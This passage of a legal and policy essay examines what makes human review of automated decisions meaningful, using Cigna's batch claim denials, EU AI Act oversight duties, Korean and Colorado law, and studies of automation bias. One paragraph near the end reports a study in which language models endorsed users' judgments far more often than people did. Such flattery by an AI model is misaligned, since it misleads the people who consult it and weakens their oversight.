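In March 2023 The Capitol Forum and ProPublica jointly reported how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. A system called PxDx checked whether Cigna accepted the claimed test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off a batch of refusals without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

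Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and that it sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. However, a patient can still be billed for a test she has already had.

The doctors could have reviewed only a few of the claims carefully. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on some claims and no time on the rest, they could have properly reviewed at most 3,000, or one in a hundred.

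The purely causal test of Baum and Laux counts any required sign-off, "however routine", so Cigna's process passes if the refusals needed a doctor's signature. But they add that the people signing off still need capacity, information and authority to make the sign-off meaningful.

The process would fail under the EU guidelines, although the GDPR does not apply to an American insurer's dealings with its American members. The doctors were presumably competent and had the authority to approve a claim, but they did not consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam judges would probably have called the doctors' part symbolic because, according to the reporters, they did not open the files or speak to patients. Under SCHUFA, a court might not need to examine the doctors' role at all. If a mismatch led to refusal in almost every case, the court could treat the mismatch as the decision.

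The regulator's guidance suggests that signing a batch is not "meaningful human involvement" under the UK Act, because the doctors applied the result routinely and used no judgment of their own. The statutory factor on profiling would help a patient less, since Cigna could argue that PxDx compares codes on a bill and does not evaluate a person. Failing the test would still matter more here than for most decisions, because the Act places tighter restrictions on health data.

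In California, the doctors would probably meet the conditions on interpreting the output and on authority, but they would fail the condition on analysis because they did not review any other relevant information. The rules might not apply anyway, since the state's privacy statute exempts much of the health information that federal law already covers. A doctor who signs batches without reading them would now also breach SB 1120's requirement to consider the patient's history.

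The process fails both parts of the Joint Committee's standard, because a doctor who has not opened a file is not informed, and one who accepts every mismatch has no view apart from the system's. It most clearly fails Crick's condition on time.

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in California in July 2023, Cigna members sued without relying on any of these definitions. They argue that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director, but that an algorithm made it. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed, including claims based on the wording of the plans. The judge decided only whether the complaint was legally sufficient and made no finding about how the doctors worked. Still, the ruling shows that an ordinary contractual promise can support a claim to a human decision if the contract names who must make it.

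### Capacity is easier to require than judgment

A law can require most of the conditions in the table directly. An employer can train officials, give them access to the records, limit their caseload and put their authority in writing, and an inspector can check all of this without reading any claims. But an official with twenty minutes and every document she needs may still follow the red flag without thinking about the claim. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, suggest that even conscientious people are prone to it.

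Some of the definitions require the reviewer to act as well as to have the capacity to act. California requires the reviewer to "analyze" the output, and the EU guidelines expect the reviewer to consider the data. It is hard to prove that a reviewer has done this. Cigna's figures can show that doctors did not judge most of the claims, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But an average of four minutes would not show that they did, since a file can stay open while the doctor does something else.

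The EDPS instead defines meaningful oversight by its results, as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. An organisation can measure that improvement over thousands of cases, but the measurement does little to show whether a person decided any one of them. An official may weigh a claimant's explanation carefully and wrongly reject it, and most people would still say that a person had decided. Another may approve every tenth file at random and happen to help an honest claimant without judging the case.

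Written reasons are better evidence that a person made the decision, because an official who has to explain why she rejected the claimant's account must normally have read it. They are less reliable now that a language model can turn a fraud score into fluent reasons for her to sign. A court could call the official as a witness, but officials could not testify about every refusal of benefits. For routine cases, a legislature can set conditions under which people are likely to exercise judgment, and treat a decision as not made by a person if those conditions were not met.

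## What do AI laws require of developers and deployers?

The EU's AI Act sets conditions of this kind for high-risk systems, but they apply to human oversight, not to the decision. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people to do so. The two are usually separate organisations with different interests, so the protection depends on how well their duties complement each other.

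Recruitment software shows the division. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a program that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and cuts 1,000 applicants for a store manager's job to five. The chain's recruiter interviews only those five. One applicant, who spent six years caring for her father, ranks 140th and is not interviewed.

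Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Scoring someone's suitability is almost certainly profiling, so the duties apply even if the software company's program only prepares the recruiter's decision.

### What the developer must build

Under Article 14, the software company must design the program so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the company must enable the recruiter to understand what the program can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the program's output, disregard or reverse a score, and stop the program safely. Interpreting the output means knowing that a score of 60 is not a 60 per cent chance of doing the job well. She could disregard or reverse a score by, for example,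 inviting the applicant in 140th place.

The article gives the recruiter these abilities without obliging her to use them. Nothing in it requires her to open the 140th application. (The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match is an exception.)

Article 14(3) lets the company choose how to provide for oversight. It can build a measure into the product, such as a screen that hides the score until the recruiter has read the CV. Or it can identify a measure for the employer to carry out, such as reading a random sample of low-scoring applications every week. The second option is cheaper for the company, but the employer may never carry out the measure.

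For hiring tools, the company assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. No outside body has to test the program before it goes on sale.

### What passes to the employer

The remaining duties divide between the two organisations as follows.

| Matter | Software company | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Explain the program's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures (Art. 13) | Use the program according to the instructions (Art. 26(1)) |
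| Overseers | Build or specify the oversight measures (Art. 14) | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Art. 26(2)) |
| Logs | Make the program record events automatically (Art. 12) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Art. 26(6)) |
| Problems in use | Collect and analyse data on performance after the sale (Art. 72) | Monitor the program, report risks and suspend use if necessary (Art. 26(5)) |
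| Notice | No duty to applicants | Tell applicants that it uses the program (Art. 26(11)) |
| Rights impact assessment | None | None, unless it provides public services (Art. 27) |

Article 26(2) helps the applicant most. It binds the employer to several of the conditions that courts and regulators have set for meaningful involvement, but it does not mention time. A recruiter with 400 files a day arguably lacks the "necessary support", but Article 26(3) preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources, and the chain would certainly cite it.

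For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) requires the logs to identify the people who verified each result, but it has no such requirement for hiring tools. The chain's logs could therefore show that the program gave the applicant 38 points at 9.14 on a Tuesday without showing whether anyone looked at her CV afterwards. Uber could not produce that kind of evidence of human review in Amsterdam. A regulator could argue that the program must record overrides because employers need to monitor them, but Article 12 does not settle this.

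The rights impact assessment would help an outsider see how oversight is supposed to work. Before first using a system, the deployer must describe who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how it will implement human oversight, and what it will do if things go wrong. It must then notify the authority of the results. But Article 27 mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The benefits office would have to do an assessment, as would a city council that bought the hiring program, while the supermarket chain would not, even though the applicant's interest in a fair chance is the same in each case.

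A deployer can also take over the developer's duties by giving a system a new, high-risk purpose, as the supermarket chain would if it told a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. The original developer must then cooperate, and since the Act's 2026 amendment this expressly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. However, the developer does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore use one sentence in its terms of use to leave the chain with a developer's duties but little of the information needed to meet them.

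### Awareness of a bias that nobody must prevent

Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The requirement is modest, because on a literal reading the developer must enable awareness of automation bias but need not reduce it.

The duty also does not match the causes of the problem. Psychologists link automation bias to the design of the screen and the information on it, but also to workload, training, tiredness, the difficulty of the task and whether people must answer for their decisions. The software company controls the screen and the manual, while the supermarket chain controls nearly everything else. If the chain pays recruiters a bonus for filling posts quickly, no setting in the program will remove their incentive to accept the scores.

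Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence" and "training" it requires can plausibly be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. This reading is sensible, but an employer facing a fine would reply that legislators mentioned the bias only in Article 14, which covers developers. Courts are usually reluctant to punish someone for breaking a duty that has to be inferred.

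The developer could appear to comply by displaying "Remember that you may be relying too heavily on this score" at the top of the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that companies will treat the duty as only requiring a notice. They reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires effective oversight, which a warning does not provide if it changes nothing. They think evidence that automation bias occurred could count as evidence that the company had failed in its duty.

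Such evidence would be hard to obtain, because a single decision rarely shows whether the recruiter deferred to the score or agreed with it. Researchers detect the bias by running experiments over many decisions, and re-creating a recruiter's working conditions for a lawsuit would cost a great deal. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only practical route for now. An expert could examine what the overseers had been told about the bias and, if the program recorded time stamps, check them for signs that the overseers were not paying attention.

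The expert would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the developer of a hiring tool defines fairness as a selection rate for every group of at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the tool fails the developer's test. Yet selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably regard the result as chance. The developer's ratio also does not bind a court, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed statistics. A recruiter could therefore follow the manual exactly and still overlook unlawful discrimination or override a lawful result.

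A developer that fears being blamed for automation bias could also design the program to make overseers distrust it. Recruiters would then overrule good recommendations, harming the employer and the applicants whom the program had rated correctly. Although the legislators never said so, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may not address this error because the legislators chose to tolerate human mistakes as long as power does not shift to the machine.

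### Who decides what "effective" means?

The Act does not define effective oversight. Article 14(2) gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but sets no measure of success. Suppose the program wrongly gives low scores to 50 good applicants and the recruiter notices ten of them. She has reduced the risk, but 40 applicants have still lost their chance. A lawyer could argue equally well that her oversight was effective or ineffective.

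Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them. A standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Once its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A developer may use another method but must then show that the method is good enough, so most companies will want the presumption.

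As of October 2026, the standards organisations had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. It covers a developer's procedures, such as how it documents its work and handles complaints. Good procedures make a good product more likely, but they give the software company no guidance on designing a screen that helps a recruiter catch a wrong score.

Even a complete set of standards would leave some of the hardest questions open. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that they do not lock in today's incomplete knowledge. But developers then could not be sure that last year's designs still complied. How many good applicants a company may wrongly reject is a question of fairness, which a committee of engineers has no special authority to settle.

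The Commission is to write guidelines for deployers. Its original task covered the requirements for high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment extended it to deployers' duties under Article 26. Because the guidelines could address workload and the power to overrule the program, they may help the applicant more than the technical standards will.

### The 2026 amendment

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit and welfare, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

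The Commission had proposed the delay because, according to the regulation's recitals, the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were to supervise companies and approve testing bodies. This had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and keeping the old date would have raised costs further without good reason. According to the recitals, the change does not lower the level of protection.

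The reasoning for the delay is strongest for developers, because the software company cannot easily redesign its product to meet a standard that does not exist, and a duty without a regulator would have protected few applicants. It is weaker for the deployer's duty in Article 26(2), because the supermarket chain needs no technical standard to train a recruiter and tell her that she may overrule the program. The legislators could have let that duty begin on time.

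In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the Digital Omnibus's changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and wanted legislators to reduce the burden. People who think it demands too little could make the same complaint, since the delay leaves some terms undefined and some duties unassigned. The criticism is accurate for the oversight rules, because the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 is unchanged in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

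The delay also exempts another sixteen months of products, because under Article 111(2) the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. If the software company first sells its program in November 2027, neither the company nor the supermarket chain takes on the high-risk duties unless the design later changes significantly, and the company may keep selling new copies. Many AI products change too often to stay exempt for long, although it is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a change of design.

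Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. If the benefits office already uses its fraud program, the claimant may have to wait until then for the Act's protection.

Other amendments affect oversight. From February 2025, developers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "support the development" of that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) will still entitle recruiters who oversee high-risk systems to proper training, but not before December 2027.

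The legislators also took machinery out of the Act's main regime. By August 2028, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, including the developer's duty to design for oversight. The list of duties to be carried over does not include Article 26, so a factory that runs a machine with an AI safety component will have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer, although workplace safety law may require something similar.

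### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in certain fields. The fields include hiring, loans and decisions about public services, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act as first passed. The hiring program would probably qualify.

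Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that operators of such systems need a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. They must also document their safety measures, but they only have to "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) also lists a plan for explaining results, and notes that a national committee can add to these duties. The Act has nothing as detailed as the abilities in Article 14, although the government has published guidelines for operators.

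Korean law differs most from EU law in whom it binds. Its duties fall on "AI business operators". Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a Korean law firm's newsletter, defines these as companies that develop and supply AI, or that use someone else's AI to offer a product or service. A business that only uses AI output in its own work, such as a company that makes videos with OpenAI's Sora, is a "user" and has no such duties. A supermarket chain that scores its own applicants looks much more like that company than like a seller of AI services.

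If that reading is right, Korean law requires the software company to arrange for human supervision but does not require the chain to supervise. The company could put a clause about trained recruiters in its sales contract, but it would have little reason to enforce the clause against a good customer, and the applicant could not enforce it herself.

The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate an operator that neglects human supervision and order it to stop or correct the violation. Only an operator that disobeys the order faces a fine, and the fine is small, at up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The order matters more, since suspending a product can cost a company far more than the fine. When it published its draft rules, the ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines, which rules them out until at least late January 2027.

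Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that civil society groups considered the regulation in the draft rules "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would harm their competitiveness. The groups have the better argument in the applicant's case, because the Act may improve the program but gives her nothing to demand from the employer that rejected her.

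### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the original as a governance framework that would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes. The replacement concentrates on notice, records and human review. The old law had also faced a lawsuit, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

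Colorado's governor signed the new law in May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) imposes duties on a deployer when software "materially influences" a consequential decision in a field such as employment, housing, lending or public benefits. Ranking applicants counts as material influence, so the supermarket chain would have to give notice that it uses the program. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, it would have to describe in plain language the program's part in the decision, and explain her rights. She could then correct factual errors in her data and ask for "meaningful human review".

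The statute defines that phrase better than most texts on human involvement do. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and be trained to conduct the review. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which here means the CV itself and not just the program's summary of it. She must also have enough information to understand the output's limits and the principal factors behind it, and be someone who "does not default to the system output". This last requirement comes closer to forbidding automation bias than anything in the EU's Article 14, and it applies to the deployer's own reviewer.

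By contrast, the chain has to review a decision only if asked, after the harm is done, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law would have required human review on appeal where technically feasible, a standard that is harder for a company to avoid. If all 995 applicants who did not get an interview asked for a review, and each review took ten minutes, the work would take one recruiter about 166 hours, or a month. The chain could plausibly call that unreasonable. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on this part of the law by January 2027 and could use them to limit this excuse.

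The developer's duties are mostly documentation. It must tell deployers about known limitations and harmful uses, describe the training data, and give instructions for monitoring and human review. Both the developer and the deployer must keep records for at least three years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs. But the developer is not expressly required to disclose the principal factors behind a score, which the reviewer needs to meet the definition. A developer that treats those factors as a trade secret could prevent a proper review.

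Exemptions narrow the law further. It does not cover a tool used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, so a program that shortened each CV without scoring it might be exempt, even if its summaries omitted important information. The law covers public benefits but excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". A benefits office in Denver would argue that its fraud score is therefore excluded. The claimant could answer that stopping her payment is a decision about eligibility, whatever the software's purpose, and it is hard to predict who would win.

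Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the state must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Individuals get no new right to sue. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises this and the law's many exemptions. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

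## Does required human oversight work?

The EU's requirement of "effective" oversight and Colorado's requirement of a reviewer who "does not default to the system output" both rest on the assumption that a trained person with enough authority can tell a good output from a bad one. Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Of the 41 policy documents he examined, twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cite evidence that these measures protect people.

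Green first claims that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, which psychologists divide into two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they follow a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

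People also reject good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode risk-score recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Of the usual remedies, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

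Green's second claim is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court knew of doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences.

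The first claim covers less than the article's title suggests. Green defines oversight as human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so his evidence does not apply to an analyst who tracks a program's error rate over months. Most of his evidence also concerns simple risk scores that predate current language models. The second claim is plausible, but Green supports it only with examples. Nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected a program if the law had not let them promise human review.

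### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests of whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then trained simple models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models' inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

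In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw twelve pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 received no AI advice, 474 received advice from a fair model, and 477 received advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

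The professionals followed fair and generic AI advice equally often. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with fair advice, while with generic advice they discriminated against women. The generic models also biased their choices against Italian applicants, and the fair models did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet these professionals often disagreed with the model. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model consistently, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. An inspector who counted these disagreements would have concluded that the professionals were deciding independently, even though the model's weak influence was enough to reverse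 the direction of discrimination.

The result casts doubt on how much the awareness that Article 14 of the AI Act requires can achieve. Everyone who used a generic model had read a warning about discrimination, and as a group they still discriminated. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped some of them.

The task was a simplified version of hiring. The professionals saw six characteristics of each applicant and could not read a CV, phone anyone or ask a colleague, and only a few euros were at stake. A recruiter who can find out why an applicant spent six years out of work might do better. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reviewers who look only at a score and a short profile, as reviewers in many organisations probably would, but weaker evidence about reviewers who investigate properly.

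In follow-up interviews, thirteen of the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and taking organisational measures alongside individual review.

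Experiments in the Dutch public sector point to a different danger, selective adherence, in which people accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants judged a teacher with the help of a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

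The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants who took a similar test shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade, and it would be hard to reproduce through training.

Automation bias remains a problem with language models. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) report that biased recommendations from these models altered résumé-screening decisions in an experiment with 528 people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions.

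### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

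Two tasks from one of these experiments show how both results can be true. The figures are the share of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people with an AI adviser scored 14 points higher than people alone, but four points lower than the AI alone. The relevant comparison depends on the legal question. If a benefits office's officials already decide every claim and the office is considering buying a fraud score, it should ask whether the officials would do better with the score. A legislature that wants to require human review of an automated process should ask whether a reviewer would improve the process.

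The pooled experiments showed the same pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. If that is right, mandatory review will improve accuracy less as AI gets better, unless the reviewer's job changes.

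Two years later, the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, although the 2024 analysis found no such effect. The team treats both patterns as hypotheses for new experiments.

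Results varied very widely between experiments, so the average cannot predict what would happen in a particular benefits office. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so most of the systems it covers are probably older than those now on sale. Some of the extracted numbers may also be wrong, because the AI agents read the papers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model audited more.

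Both analyses also set a higher standard than most laws do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds and corrects bad outputs. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either alone. Even where the pair does worse than the better of the two alone, a benefits office may still need someone who can stop the program when a faulty update starts flagging every claim.

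### When a reviewer helps

Simple arithmetic shows why accurate software is hard to review. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one. Let *a* be the share of the program's outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. Review increases accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*.

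Suppose an official corrects 60 per cent of the program's errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its correct outputs. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 60 errors and creates 45, a small gain. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she is just as skilled but has far fewer errors to find, so she corrects six and creates about 50.

As with the insurer's refusals, the extra errors may still be worth accepting. If all 1,000 outputs are decisions to stop someone's benefit, the review prevents six wrongful stops but causes about 50 undue payments. The review is worthwhile only if a wrongful stop is more than about eight times as bad as an undue payment.

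The best way to improve these odds is to give the reviewer information that the program lacks. The clearest example comes from a child-protection system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on the highest risk it predicted for any child involved. Staff decided whether to send an investigator. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with those they should have seen.

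The staff noticed many of the errors. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose score was lower than it should have been, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators later agreed with them, opening a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. These were trained staff making real decisions about children, conditions that few laboratory experiments can reproduce.

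De-Arteaga and colleagues think three conditions helped. Staff could still see the correct data in the original records, they had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. The researchers could not vary these conditions to test them, and the third will disappear as new staff replace those who worked without a score.

The result is less encouraging for someone like the housing claimant, whose problem is a false alarm. Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk cases for investigation, which staff could skip only if a supervisor agreed. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all marked cases, and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake because of the fault. People are afraid of ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, and a benefits official who pays a flagged claim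 probably feels a milder version of that fear.

A reviewer without extra information can easily do harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to change their minds about whether a sample was above or below a 25 per cent threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger.

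The study puts the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560 assessments). That figure probably understates the risk, because the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right. A hospital would want to know how often a specialist abandons a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. Green and others recommend a popular safeguard, which is to have people record a preliminary judgment before they see the machine's. The sample is small, but the experts in this study did so and still lost slightly more correct answers than they gained after seeing the AI's advice.

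Feedback is the condition organisations most often neglect. The hiring professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study lacked it, and a benefits office would find it hard to provide. The office may learn about fraud among the claims it paid, but an honest claimant who gives up after a refusal looks the same in its records as a fraudster who does, so an official can wrongly stop payments for years without seeing any sign of the error.

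In *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich draws the more radical conclusion that people should commit in advance to following AI advice, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. Himmelreich argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the advice just when it would help them most. An advance commitment would make sense if the software were reliably better in the cases that people misjudge, but it would also have bound the Allegheny staff to the faulty scores. If the AI were more accurate than the experts on the tumour samples, a commitment would make more sense there than in a housing claim where the decisive fact is a payroll clerk's typing error that appears nowhere in the program's data.

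### Proof before use

Green would make institutions prove that human review works, rather than abolish it. Before a public agency uses an algorithm in important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Researchers would test how people and the algorithm perform together, first with lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. The agency could use the algorithm to support human decisions only if the evidence showed that it improved them.

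In a second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green models this stage on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep recording how its staff used the algorithm, including whether they overrode it more often for one racial group than for another.

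Green's proposal would reverse the burden of proof. Claimants now have to show that an official's review was only a formality. Under the proposed rule, the office would have to show in advance that its officials catch wrong flags. The rule would also produce the evidence that experts lack when they try to prove automation bias in court. Its weakness is that a test before launch measures people who know that researchers are watching and who have not yet grown used to the program. An audit that plants known errors in officials' daily work could check whether they stay alert.

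Trials are also expensive. A small town cannot run one with hundreds of officials, and the errors that matter most may be too rare for a small trial to detect. If the program wrongly flags one claim in 100, a test with 200 ordinary files would contain about two such errors. Several towns that use the same program could share a trial, or the developer could run one. But the results would apply to another office only if its officials had similar caseloads and access to similar records.

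### The people around the system

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that a focus on one person and one machine misses much of what makes oversight work. She draws on research on expertise in fields such as radiology and policing, which suggests that professionals acquire and maintain their knowledge through dealings with other people. She concludes that the ability to oversee AI depends on the same relationships: the ones that professionals using a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect.

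In the benefits office, an official puzzled by a mismatch might once have asked a colleague, who remembered that this employer's payroll records were often wrong. A precise-looking fraud score gives her less reason to ask. Consulting a chatbot instead may be worse, because it is more likely than a colleague to agree with her. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgments 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that flattered them.

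This account explains some results that a focus on the screen cannot, such as the hiring professionals' loyalty to their employers. That example also shows that relationships can make oversight worse. A recruiter who talks mostly to her manager may learn to care about filling posts quickly. Banks has not compared offices that follow her theory with offices that do not.

A regulator can require arrangements that make it likely that colleagues will consult one another in good faith, though a court cannot order them to do so. The regulator could require an office to set aside time for officials to discuss disputed cases, its software company to answer error reports within a fixed period, and officials to contact a claimant before they stop her payment. The Amsterdam judges gave weight to this kind of contact in the Uber case. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) considers how judges could help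 oversee the decision-support systems they use.

### Is accuracy the right aim?

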